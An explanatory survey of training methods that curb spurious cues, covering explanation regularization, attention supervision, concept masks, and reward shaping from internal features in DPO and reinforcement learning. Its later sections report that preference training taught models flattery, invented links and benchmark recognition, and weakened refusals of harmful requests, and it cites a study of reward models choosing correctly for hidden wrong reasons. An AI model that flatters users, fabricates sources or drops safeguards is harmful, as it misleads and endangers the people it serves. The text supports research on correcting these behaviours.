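If the developer chose λ using held-out reviews from the same source, they would pick a weight below 0.05, because it gives 95% accuracy rather than 90%. Ross and colleagues had the same problem in choosing λ. The developer could instead hold out some of the 50 reviews that break the pattern and choose λ by worst-group accuracy. With 25 reviews in a group, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a model that uses only the cue from one that uses only the content, but too large for fine-tuning λ.

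If the training data contain no exceptions, the developer has to write some or choose the penalty weight by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the smallest weight at which the penalised overlap stops falling. Penalising random directions with the same weight would then show how much of any change comes from the penalty's size alone.

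## Training a model's attributions to match human rationales

A developer needs an attribution score for each token to penalise a full language model's use of a cue word. In explanation regularization, the developer computes these scores for a training example, compares them with a person's rationale, and adds the mismatch to the loss.

Explanation regularization developed from the 2017 penalty on input gradients, which only lowered a network's sensitivity to features that a person had marked irrelevant. Explanation regularization usually also raises the attributions of the relevant words. Unlike a penalty on SAE latents, it needs no list of unwanted concepts, because it treats everything outside the rationale as unwanted.

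### Adding the mismatch to the loss

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, write the training loss as

L = L_task + λΦ(r̂, r)

r̂ gives each token's attribution, a number between 0 and 1, and r is the rationale, with 1 for each marked token and 0 for the rest. Φ measures the mismatch between them, for instance by the mean squared difference.

Suppose a positive review reads "parcel arrived perfect", where "parcel" is the cue word. The annotator marked only "perfect", so the rationale is (0, 0, 1). If the model's attributions are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the mismatch is (0.7² + 0.1² + 0.8²)/3 = 0.38. The model already labels the review correctly, so the task loss is small and hardly changes the weights. Penalizing the mismatch still changes them. If the attributions move to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the mismatch falls to 0.02. The method can therefore work even if the cue and the label agree on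 every example in the dataset.

Other choices of Φ are stricter or looser. Order loss, a looser one, only requires every marked token to score higher than every unmarked one. It is zero for the attributions (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), where the third token is marked and the first is the cue, even though the cue accounts for 40% of the total. This tolerance helps when annotators mark words carelessly, but it lets the model keep much of its reliance on the cue.

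### Gradients, attention weights and learned extractors

For text, developers compute the gradient with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents it on entry to the model. Joshi and colleagues multiply this gradient by the embedding itself. The attribution is then already a derivative, and training has to work out how it changes with the model's weights, which takes a second derivative. If g = ∂f/∂x is the gradient of the output *f* with respect to an input *x*, the penalty g² changes with a weight θ at the rate

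∂(g²)/∂θ = 2g · ∂²f/∂θ∂x

Software can compute this by differentiating through the backward pass that produced *g*, but doing so takes extra time and memory. Integrated gradients would multiply that overhead because they require many backward passes for each example.

Training attention weights to match human rationales takes less computation. These weights determine how much each token's vector contributes when a layer updates another token's vector. The model computes them while producing its answer, so training on them requires only first derivatives. However, a weight describes only how one part of one layer combines its inputs, and those inputs already contain information from other tokens.

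A learned extractor, which is a model trained to produce the scores, also avoids second derivatives, but its scores may have little to do with how the classifier decides. Developers can train an extractor for faithfulness, meaning that its scores reflect what the classifier uses. Joshi and colleagues left this out because it took a lot of computation, so they trained their extractor, UNIREX, only to match human rationales and to help with the task.

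### What ER-Test found under shift

In 2022, most studies of explanation regularization measured accuracy only on data like the training data. ER-Test added three kinds of out-of-distribution test:

- Unseen datasets contain the same task from another source.
- Contrast sets contain test examples that people have edited to change the meaning, as from "big dog" to "small dog". A model gets credit only if it answers the original and all its edited versions correctly.
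- Functional tests contain artificial sentences built from templates, which test vocabulary, logic, the handling of names, and robustness to changes such as typos.

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned BigBird-Base, a small language model, on two tasks. For sentiment, they trained it on short film reviews from SST and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and longer film reviews. For natural language inference, they trained it on e-SNLI, which includes human explanations, and tested it on MultiNLI. The contrast sets came from IMDb film reviews and an inference dataset called LIT.

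The table shows the results on unseen datasets when Φ is the mean absolute difference. The sentiment figures are accuracy and the inference figures are F1, both in percent and averaged over three seeds:

| Attribution | SST (in-distribution) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (in-distribution) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
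| Gradient | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Learned extractor | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

For sentiment, the gains appeared only under shift. All 18 combinations of attribution and Φ scored between 93.8% and 94.9% on SST, so a developer looking only at in-distribution accuracy would have seen no reason to use the method. The largest gain, on long film reviews, is the least certain because accuracy there without rationales had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over the three seeds. One poor run could account for much of the difference.

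The pattern is less clear for inference. Joshi and colleagues write that no variant improved significantly in-distribution, but their table shows F1 on e-SNLI rising from 76.2 to as much as 79.1, a larger gain than the best on Amazon or Yelp. They also tested each variant at the 5% level and mention no correction for multiple tests. With 18 variants and four unseen datasets, three or four of the 72 comparisons would appear significant by chance.

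On the IMDb contrast sets, the gradient variant in the table raised the score from 73.9% to 81.5%. On LIT, gradient and attention variants scored between 14.9% and 19.3%, compared with 16.8% without rationales. Gradient variants also failed fewer functional tests, while attention variants had mixed results and the learned extractor failed more.

It is still unclear how many rationales the method needs. Joshi and colleagues tested it with gradient attributions, providing rationales for 5%, 15%, 50% or all of the sentiment training examples. When they chose 5% of the examples because the ordinary model's highest attributions on them were unusually low, the model did about as well on the unseen datasets as it did with rationales for every example. With rationales for a random 5%, accuracy on long film reviews was 92.4%. It was 86.2% with 15%, and 89.8% both with 50% and without any rationales.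 More rationales should not make the method worse, so much of this variation is probably noise. On the functional tests, rationales helped only when all the training examples had them.

Joshi and colleagues also tried replacing individual rationales with two published lists of sentiment words, marking every word that appeared in them. The results on the unseen datasets were often as good. Such a list requires almost no annotation effort, and in the review example it would include "perfect" and leave out "parcel". It would not help if the cue were itself a sentiment word. On the functional tests, only one of the six variants trained this way beat the model without rationales.

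### Supervising attention in natural language inference

Models trained on SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI, can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) used human explanations to make BERT pay more attention to both sentences.

One of their examples pairs "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" with "A dog is sleeping in his bed". An annotator explained the contradiction by writing that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. Ignoring common words such as "a", four words in the pair also occur in the explanation: "dog" and "swims" in the first sentence, and "dog" and "sleeping" in the second. Each gets a target of one quarter. The loss is

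L = L_task + (λ/H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

where dᵢ is the target for token *i*, and aₕᵢ is the attention that head *h* gives it. A head is one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer, and H is the number of heads supervised. Stacey and colleagues supervised the attention from the marker token at the start of the input, whose final vector BERT uses to classify the pair. They tried each of the 12 heads in the last layer in turn and got the best results by supervising only the three that benefited most.

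As a control, they shuffled the targets within each sentence, which keeps the amount of supervision the same but removes the information in the explanations. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Test set | No supervision | Explanations | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| MultiNLI | 72.4 | 73.3 | 71.4 |
| HANS | 56.8 | 58.4 | not reported |
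| ANLI | 31.8 | 31.4 | not reported |

SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test examples that a model misclassifies when given only the second sentence. HANS contains examples on which simple rules about sentence structure fail. ANLI contains examples that people wrote to be difficult for models.

The gains are small but well supported, at least on SNLI and MultiNLI. Stacey and colleagues averaged over 25 seeds and chose λ on SNLI validation data, not the shifted sets. Their shuffled control did worse than no rationale supervision. The gain on HANS was not significant after correcting for the number of test sets, and on ANLI both models did no better than guessing among three labels. BERT scored 72% on MultiNLI without rationale supervision, far above the 46 F1 of the model in ER-Test, so the large gains in ER-Test may partly reflect a weak starting point.

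Training on explanations has often failed to improve models. Stacey and colleagues cite Camburu and colleagues (2018), Kumar and Talukdar (2020), and Hase and Bansal (2021), none of whom improved natural language inference this way. These studies used explanations as text for the model to read or write, not as targets for its attributions. Stacey and colleagues also reran LIREx, a later method of this kind that writes an explanation for each possible label before choosing one. It raised accuracy on SNLI by 1.0 point, more than their own method did, but lowered it on MultiNLI by 0.9 points and left SNLI-hard unchanged, despite having four times as many parameters.

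### Gradients that are small in the wrong places

A gradient describes how the output responds to a very small change, which can be misleading when the output responds in a sudden jump. Let x = 1 if the cue word is present and 0 if it is absent, and suppose the model's probability of "positive" is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − 0.5)))

With k = 2, the cue moves the probability from 0.27 to 0.73, and the gradient is 0.39 at both x = 0 and x = 1. With k = 20, the cue moves the probability from almost 0 to almost 1, but the gradient at both points is only 0.0009. Training could therefore reduce a gradient penalty by making the model rely more on the cue.

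Ghitu and colleagues address this by penalising the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training example:

λ max_{‖ξ‖≤ε} ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

As before, *m* marks the irrelevant features, and ξ is a change to them of size at most ε. In the example with k = 20, this penalty includes the gradient of 5 at x = 0.5 if ε is at least 0.5. Computing the exact maximum is intractable for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues sample changes at random, search for the worst change by following gradients, or calculate an upper bound on the maximum.

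Words cannot be changed by small amounts, so the text versions replace the marked words with others from a list of known spurious words and penalize the largest resulting gradients. They still check the gradient only at actual words, so they would miss a function like the one above, which is flat at both ends.

Even so, it worked well on a text dataset with a perfect cue. Ghitu and colleagues put "spielberg" at the start of every positive IMDb review in the training set and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test set, they inserted one of the two names at random, in a random position. These are BERT's results in percent, with the standard deviation over runs for the worst group:

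| Training | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Original gradient penalty | 71.4 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| Robust penalty, random replacements | 78.2 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| Robust penalty, worst replacement found | 86.8 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |

This is the 100% version of the review example, and all the figures measure performance under shift. But the developer knew the exact cue words, and the results varied widely between runs.

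An experiment on images raises doubts about how gradient penalties work. Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training images that had masks in Decoy MNIST, the digits with grey patches. This didn't affect worst-group accuracy for the older methods or for the version that searches for the worst change, but changing the weight decay did. They conclude that weight decay either produces most of the improvement in many earlier methods or is indispensable to them. Only the version that calculates an upper bound worked equally well without weight decay, and they did not run that version on BERT.

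They also tested deliberately flawed masks. Enlarging the masks to cover relevant features did the most harm, while shrinking them had little effect. Annotators who mark irrelevant words should therefore leave out any they are unsure about.

### Concept masks for images

Annotating rationales by hand takes time, but for images other models can now do it. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, start with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, much as a language model processes tokens. Their method has three steps:

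1. GPT-4o-mini lists visible features for each class, such as "wings" and "long beak" for a bird.
2. A segmentation model finds these features in each training image. Together they form the concept mask.
3. Fine-tuning raises the classifier's relevance scores inside the mask and lowers them outside it.

They compute relevance with AttnLRP, a method that passes the score for a class backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. If Φₚ is the relevance of position *p*, the alignment loss is

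−0.5 · mean_{p in mask} log Φₚ − 1.2 · mean_{p outside} log(1 − Φₚ)

A second loss term keeps the classifier's predictions stable by training it towards the class it already considers most likely.

Elisha and colleagues used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. They tested the result on five shifted benchmarks. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of them and for ordinary ImageNet images. The averages cover three transformers and one convolutional network:

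| Test images | Classes used in fine-tuning | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation (in-distribution) | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that ordinary models misclassify | +7.3 | +8.0 |
| ObjectNet, unusual backgrounds and viewpoints | +6.1 | +6.5 |
| ImageNet-R, art and cartoons | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +2.4 | +0.8 |

The fifth benchmark, SI-Score, artificially moves, rotates and resizes objects. The ViT-B model's accuracy on the rotated objects rose from 40.3% to 52.2%. The gains were largest where backgrounds are misleading and smaller for art and sketches, which often have little background. This pattern fits the claim that the method reduces reliance on backgrounds, as does the improvement on classes missing from the fine-tuning data.

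Most of the benefit seems to come from separating the object from its background, with the finer concepts adding a little. When Elisha and colleagues used masks of whole objects instead of concepts, ViT-B's accuracy rose from 16.1% to 24.1% on ImageNet-A and from 35.1% to 41.7% on ObjectNet. With concept masks, it reached 26.1% and 42.3%. However, their ImageNet-A figures for ViT-B with concept masks range from 24.1% to 27.8% in different parts of the paper, a wider gap than that between the two kinds of mask.

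A text version would need a similar list of concepts for each label, a model to mark the relevant words, and an attribution method that works on text. For the reviews, a language model could probably list concepts such as "product works" and "arrived damaged" and highlight the matching phrases. AttnLRP is a realistic option for the attribution method because it was designed for transformers.

The harder problem is that text, unlike a photograph, has no background to mask. The meaning of "not perfect" depends on both words together, and sarcasm may depend on a sentence elsewhere in the review. A tone or persona is spread over the whole text, so no mask can separate it from the content. A model that writes long answers would also need a separate set of attributions for each part of its output. The method therefore suits classification with a local cue, such as the word "parcel".

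The term that keeps predictions stable would also need to change. A review model that already follows the cue is wrong on the 50 reviews that break the pattern, and training it towards its own predictions would reinforce those errors. The true labels would be a safer target for the reviews, but on images they worked less well under shift, giving 21.4% on ImageNet-A compared with 24.1% for the model's own predictions.

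### Right attributions, wrong computation

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can produce the right attributions and still base its answer on something else. The steep function above is one example. Ghitu and colleagues also cite Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), who drastically changed gradient explanations by making tiny changes to the input that left the prediction the same.

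Attention has a different weakness, because by BERT's last layer the vector at "perfect" may already contain information about "parcel". The supervised heads could then give all their attention to "perfect" while "parcel" still decided the answer. Stacey and colleagues also left nine of the 12 heads in that layer unsupervised. AttnLRP ensures that the relevance scores add up to the model's output, but the total would be the same whether a score of 0.9 belonged to "parcel" or "perfect".

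There is some evidence that this happens in practice. In ER-Test, the learned extractor was trained to match human rationales, but the classifier did worse on several shifted datasets than one trained without rationales. Joshi and colleagues suspect the cause was the lack of training for faithfulness. Elisha and colleagues report that without the term that keeps predictions stable, the relevance maps closely resemble the masks but accuracy drops severely. In their own comparison, accuracy on ordinary images drops only modestly, from 81.5% before fine-tuning to 79.8%, but the gain on ImageNet-A shrinks from 8.0 points to 1.9.

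Defenders can reply that the gains under shift are real, whatever the attributions mean. If training had changed only the explanations, BERT's accuracy on the reviews with random names would not have risen from 50% to 87%. The shuffled control also makes it unlikely that the improvement in inference came from regularization in general. Supervising some attention heads also changed unsupervised heads in the layer below, where the share of attention on the first sentence and the separator after it rose from 31% to 55%.

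Better attributions may also help. When Elisha and colleagues replaced AttnLRP with GradCAM, an older method, accuracy fell from 27.8% to 25.9% on ImageNet-A and from 48.5% to 43.3% on ImageNet-R. They credit AttnLRP's greater faithfulness, but it could also have done better because its signal is smoother and easier to optimise.

These replies justify training on attributions, but not judging the result by the same attributions. Elisha and colleagues also report that relevance maps overlap more with objects' true outlines after fine-tuning, with the overlap rising from 62.9% to 68.2% for ViT-B. The fine-tuning optimised the maps for a very similar target, so this increase is much weaker evidence than accuracy on shifted images.

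### Training on written rationales

A model can also learn to write reasons that match a person's. The training signal then comes from the model's text instead of its internals. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) applies this method to generative reward models, which compare two answers, write down their reasons, and then choose the better one. Developers use these choices as rewards when training other models.

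In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, choose the answer that people preferred. o3 cites the excessive length of the other answer, as the human judge did, while o3-mini cites the emojis and a heading that claims the advertisements are under 100 characters. Wang and colleagues call a correct choice made for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", though the term usually refers to a model hiding its aims.

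They split the human rationales into separate points and had a language model match these one to one with the reasons the reward model wrote. The reward is

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

where R_outcome is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. R_rationale is higher if the model finds more of the human reasons and lists them first. Suppose a person gave four reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. At the first match, one of one reasons is correct, and at the second, two of three are, so R_rationale is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the model chose the wrong answer, the total reward is 0 however good its reasons are.

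Compared with rewarding only correct choices, this raised accuracy by 3% on RM-Bench and 7% on JudgeBench, two benchmarks separate from the training data. The average share of human reasons that the model found rose from 25% to 37%. The accuracy gains are some evidence of generalization, but neither benchmark isolates a cue that changes between training and testing.

This reward isn't an interpretability signal in the sense used here, because it doesn't use gradients, attention weights or activations. The faithfulness objection also applies. The model writes its reasons before it chooses, so they can influence the choice, but it could still write that one answer is too long and choose the other because of its emojis.

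## Using internal features as rewards in preference and reinforcement learning

Chatbot developers usually finish training by comparing whole answers. The comparisons don't record why one answer was preferred, so training rewards everything the preferred answers have in common.

### How formatting and flattery enter the reward

Dolci, the open preference dataset that Bhalla and colleagues audited, includes a complaint from a user who can't find out what a photon is. The chosen answer calls the user's concern "profoundly valid" before explaining anything. The rejected answer is a short definition followed by a paragraph that calls the definition accurate and concise. The chosen answer may well have been chosen for its explanation of the physics, but training on it also makes its flattery more likely.

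Another Dolci prompt is a request for a dataset that suits a research idea. Both answers give the right one, COCO, but the chosen answer explains what COCO contains, while the rejected answer is just "coco". Pairs like this also teach the model to recognise benchmarks, which makes its later benchmark scores harder to trust.

Length is another common cue. The dataset behind *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) contains 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from reinforcement learning. The high-reward answers have a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the low-reward ones. Finished solutions may take more words, but a model trained on such rewards could still learn to be long-winded.

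### The best policy is a tilted copy of the starting one

Reinforcement learning from preferences usually maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

The policy π is the model's distribution over answers *y* to a prompt *x*, and π₀ is the policy at the start of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A larger β keeps π closer to π₀.

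Bhalla and colleagues build on a known solution to this problem:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, solve the equation for the reward, which gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into J for a single prompt gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

Only the last term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π = π\*. So the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its reward, which Bhalla and colleagues call an exponential tilt.

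They then treat the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that influences the preference, such as accuracy or flattery. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, each concept contributes its own factor to the tilt. If *s* measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept, training on r′ = r − λs divides out that concept's factor.

Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 2.0 and a concept score of 1.2, while a plainer answer has a reward of 1.5 and a score of 0.2. With λ = 0.6, the shaped rewards are

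2.0 − 0.6 × 1.2 = 1.28

1.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.38

The shaped reward reverses the preference. If the two answers were equally likely at the start and β is 1, the original reward makes the flattering answer e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as the plain one, while the shaped reward makes it e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90 times as likely. With β = 0.1, those ratios would be about 148 and 0.37, because a weaker pull towards the starting policy magnifies the effect of every difference in reward.

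The right value of λ is the amount that flattery adds to the reward per unit of score. At that value, the model has no incentive to change its original rate of flattery. A larger λ pushes the rate below the original level. If λ were below 0.5, the flattering answer in this example would still get the higher reward.

The argument assumes that the concepts are independent. If clearly organised answers also tend to use bold text, subtracting a score for bold removes some of the reward for being organised. The argument also assumes that *s* measures the concept correctly.

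#### The same correction in DPO

DPO, the method in these experiments, has no separate reward model. Bhalla and colleagues therefore add the concept scores to its loss for each pair of answers:

L = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Here σ is the logistic function, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Δ is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability due to training, minus the change in the rejected answer's.

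Adding the score inside σ lowers the value of βΔ that minimizes the loss. Suppose annotators choose the flattering answer 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5, since σ(0.5) = 0.62. The average loss is lowest when the whole expression inside σ equals 0.5. The scores contribute 0.6 × (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.6, so βΔ is −0.1 at the minimum, which equals the gap between the shaped rewards, 1.28 − 1.38.

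This balance depends on annotators sometimes disagreeing. If the flattering answer always won, the loss would keep falling as Δ grew, and the offset would only weaken the push to increase Δ, from 0.5 to σ(−0.6) = 0.35 at the start of training. When a cue always predicts the preferred answer, reward shaping in DPO may slow the learning of the cue without limiting how strongly the model eventually relies on it.

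The other interventions Bhalla and colleagues compare can be understood in the same way. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting (with requests such as "use bold formatting heavily") both supply the concept during training, so the weights need to change less to produce it. Data filtering removes either whole pairs in which the concept seems to explain the preference (example filtering) or only the words or tokens that express it (token filtering).

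### Traits planted in 5% of the data

The first experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci. Bhalla and colleagues added one trait at a time to the training data: formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, conflict avoidance, or a habit of mentioning goblins. They rewrote about 87,000 supervised examples to show the trait, then replaced 13,680 preference pairs with new ones in which the chosen answer had the trait and the rejected answer was neutral. Each change affected roughly 5% of the data.

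They needed the supervised examples because a tilt can only multiply the probability an answer already has. If the starting model almost never mentions goblins, DPO would have to distort it badly to make goblins common. With both changes, a small share of the data was enough to make goblins turn up in about half of the answers on a set of reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting all reduced the traits substantially, though by different amounts for different traits. Token filtering reduced them less, except for goblins. A filter can remove the word "goblin", whereas formality affects the wording of the whole answer.

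The concept directions detected the traits almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.96 to 1.00 on 200 new prompts. The test was easy because GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted answers and the examples that defined the directions. Results varied much more when Bhalla and colleagues used the same directions to produce the traits. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combined the trait, relevance and fluency, the direction for overconfidence scored 1.58 and the one for avoiding conflict only 0.20. This supports reward shaping when a direction detects a concept well but produces it poorly, because shaping only requires detection.

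Removing a style can also expose other faults. In one sample, a user asked about a vaguely remembered case of forged medical testimony on marijuana. The model trained to hedge gave a heavily qualified answer about a real report from 1944. The model with reward shaping confidently offered "United States v. Dudley and Stephens", which seems to be a garbled version of an English case about cannibalism at sea. One sample doesn't establish a pattern, but a developer who penalises hedging should check whether factual accuracy falls.

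### Over-stylised answers

The next experiment used the unaltered Dolci data, which made Llama-3.1-8B use more bold text, emoji, horizontal rules, tables and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of these five styles in each training run and measured all five by searching the text for their symbols. They express the result as recovery:

recovery = (rate after DPO − rate with the intervention) / (rate after DPO − rate before DPO)

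For example, if DPO raised the share of answers with bold text from 20% to 60% and an intervention lowered it to 30%, recovery would be 30/40 = 75%. Values above 100% mean that the model uses the style less than it did before DPO.

Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery overall, generally with little loss of accuracy on a 17-task benchmark suite, but the results depended heavily on the choice of detector. Bhalla and colleagues tried difference-in-means directions, linear probes and SAE latents with filtering, shaping and steering. They used attention probes, which score each token after weighing the earlier ones, only for filtering and shaping. They also tried a more flexible version of steering, in which a small trained module changes activations at every layer.

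Nearly all the methods affected styles they hadn't targeted. In token filtering, a linear probe for one style acted more like a probe for style in general, and the same probes did poorly in reward shaping. SAE latents were more selective but reduced formatting less overall. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the splitting of concepts described earlier. A latent for bold text in one kind of document doesn't affect bold text in other kinds, which also limits how much it can remove.

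I suspect that some of the trouble with linear probes came from how they were trained. The table gives F1 scores for detecting each style in individual tokens of held-out text:

| Detector | Bold | Emoji | Rule | Table | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe used in the experiment | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Linear probe trained to classify tokens | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
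| Attention probe used in the experiment | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear probes in the experiment had learned to score styled text above other text. A linear probe trained on labelled tokens was a much better detector, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't use it in the interventions, so the experiment doesn't show that linear probes are unsuitable.

Searching the text for symbols also identifies these styles perfectly, without reading any activations. Bhalla and colleagues used such searches to filter examples and for inoculation prompting, but not to filter tokens or shape rewards. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether an internal signal is better than a text search, and for em dashes I doubt it is.

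### Weakened safeguards

Refusal is harder to find by searching the text. DPO made all four models tested more willing to help with harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues computed a refusal direction from the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, then scored every answer in the preference data by its highest projection onto that direction.

Since they wanted more refusal here, they made λ negative. Pairs in which the chosen answer refuses then push harder, and those in which the chosen answer complies while the rejected one refuses count for less. Example filtering simply drops the 5% of pairs that most favour compliance over refusal. The table gives percentages for the smallest and largest Llama models. The harmful-response rate is an average over several safety benchmarks:

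| Training | 8B: harmful responses | 8B: harmless requests answered | 8B: accuracy | 70B: harmful responses | 70B: harmless requests answered | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.7 | 88.8 | 40.4 | 7.4 | 88.4 | 50.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7 | 98.8 | 43.4 | 19.7 | 97.6 | 62.3 |
| Example filtering | 15.6 | 96.0 | 42.9 | 5.0 | 94.0 | 62.2 |
| Steering on chosen answers | 5.9 | 82.0 | 42.8 | 17.9 | 98.4 | 62.9 |
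| Steering on rejected answers | – | – | – | 8.8 | 98.8 | 62.4 |
| Reward shaping | 4.0 | 84.4 | 42.5 | 0.3 | 85.6 | 63.1 |

Reward shaping produced the lowest rate of harmful responses in all four models and kept most or all of the accuracy gained from DPO. With a larger λ, it can also train models to refuse more often than the data alone would teach them to, whereas filtering can only stop them from learning something in the data.

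The table only weakly supports Bhalla and colleagues' description of reward shaping as the only method that fairly consistently refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Both models answered fewer harmless requests after reward shaping than before DPO. With example filtering, harmful responses fell to the pre-DPO level or lower, and the models still answered at least 94% of harmless requests. I would probably choose filtering for a general-purpose assistant. Reward shaping did much better on the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, with 3.4% harmful responses and 96.4% of harmless requests answered. Bhalla and colleagues used the same λ there as on the 70B model, so the difference probably comes from the models or their preference data. The table also shows each method at its best setting, apparently chosen on these same benchmarks.

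Steering on chosen answers worked on the small Llama model but hardly at all on the large one. This method pushes the activations away from refusal in the hope that the weights will learn to compensate. Bhalla and colleagues got a better result on the large model by steering towards refusal on the rejected answers. The added direction then accounts for the refusals in those answers, so training pushes the weights less strongly away from refusal. They left inoculation prompting out of this comparison because it brought no consistent improvement.

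### Habits that appear in only a few contexts

The audit of Dolci had also found habits tied to particular kinds of prompt. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four of these in Llama-3.1-8B and tested each on 100 prompts. Recovery here uses the same formula as for the styles:

| Habit | Before DPO | After DPO | Lowest with an intervention | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark behind an anonymous description | 8% | 25% | 23%, reward shaping | 12% |
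| Recurring tropes in questionable fan fiction (score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83, keyword filter | 7% |
| Made-up links on sensitive topics (number) | 37 | 412 | 354, filter for links | 15% |
| Praise for the user's physics question (score) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80, reward shaping | 44% |

Only the reduction in links was statistically significant, and 354 invented links is still nearly ten times the original number. The filter had removed 9,732 preference pairs, 3.75% of the data. The model must therefore have learned much of this habit from something other than the obvious examples, perhaps a general preference for detailed answers.

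Bhalla and colleagues blame the assumption of independence. Flattery about physics combines a topic with a manner, and the data contain little flattery on other topics that could separate the two. The DPO formula suggests another limit, since the offset has no effect at any λ when the chosen and rejected answers are equally flattering and s⁺ − s⁻ is zero. This fits their results on general sycophancy, which was already high before DPO. Reward shaping returned it roughly to that level, and larger values of λ lowered accuracy without reducing sycophancy further.

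Restricting the offset to one context can work when the data contain enough of that context. A further experiment rewarded a poetic style only in about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, 2.4% of Dolci. The model gained 40 Elo points (a rating based on pairwise comparisons) on a creative-writing benchmark, with almost no change in its reasoning accuracy or its answers to other prompts. A developer could use the same restriction to discourage flattery about physics without affecting encouragement elsewhere, but that would require a cleaner signal than the physics experiment had.

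The tests of traits, styles and safeguards change the dataset by using prompts from outside Dolci, but none of them reverses a spurious cue as the second website did in the review example. Bhalla and colleagues measured whether the model expressed the concept less and whether it kept its general ability, but not whether it became more accurate on data where formatting or flattery no longer correlates with quality. The results are better evidence for control over unwanted habits than for robustness.

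### Rewarding a model for correcting its own claims

An internal feature can also supply most of the reward, rather than correct an existing one. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to reduce hallucination. Checking every claim in a long answer with a strong model and web searches is slow and expensive, but a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is doubtful, even when the answer expresses no doubt. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), uses probes to extract this information. This study and the one by Bhalla and colleagues both come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability.

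Prasad and colleagues worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and looked them up on the web. These labels trained the probes, which read the activations of the original Gemma. The method then works as follows:

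1. Gemma writes an answer, and a localisation probe marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the probability is high enough, a separate prompt asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct the claim.
4. A reward probe scores the response. One probe judges retractions, and another judges corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

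The full reward is the probe's score multiplied by two judgements from the original Gemma, one on whether the response is legible and one on whether it is on topic. A correction with a probe score of 0.8 therefore gets no reward if the text is gibberish. Retracting a claim is easier than finding the right answer, so Prasad and colleagues also adjusted the reward to keep about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Without this adjustment, the model might have learned to retract everything.

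#### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The finished system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 hallucinated claims in the original model's answers, 10 disappeared because training had made the model more accurate. Another 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The corrections and retractions themselves resolved another 13.

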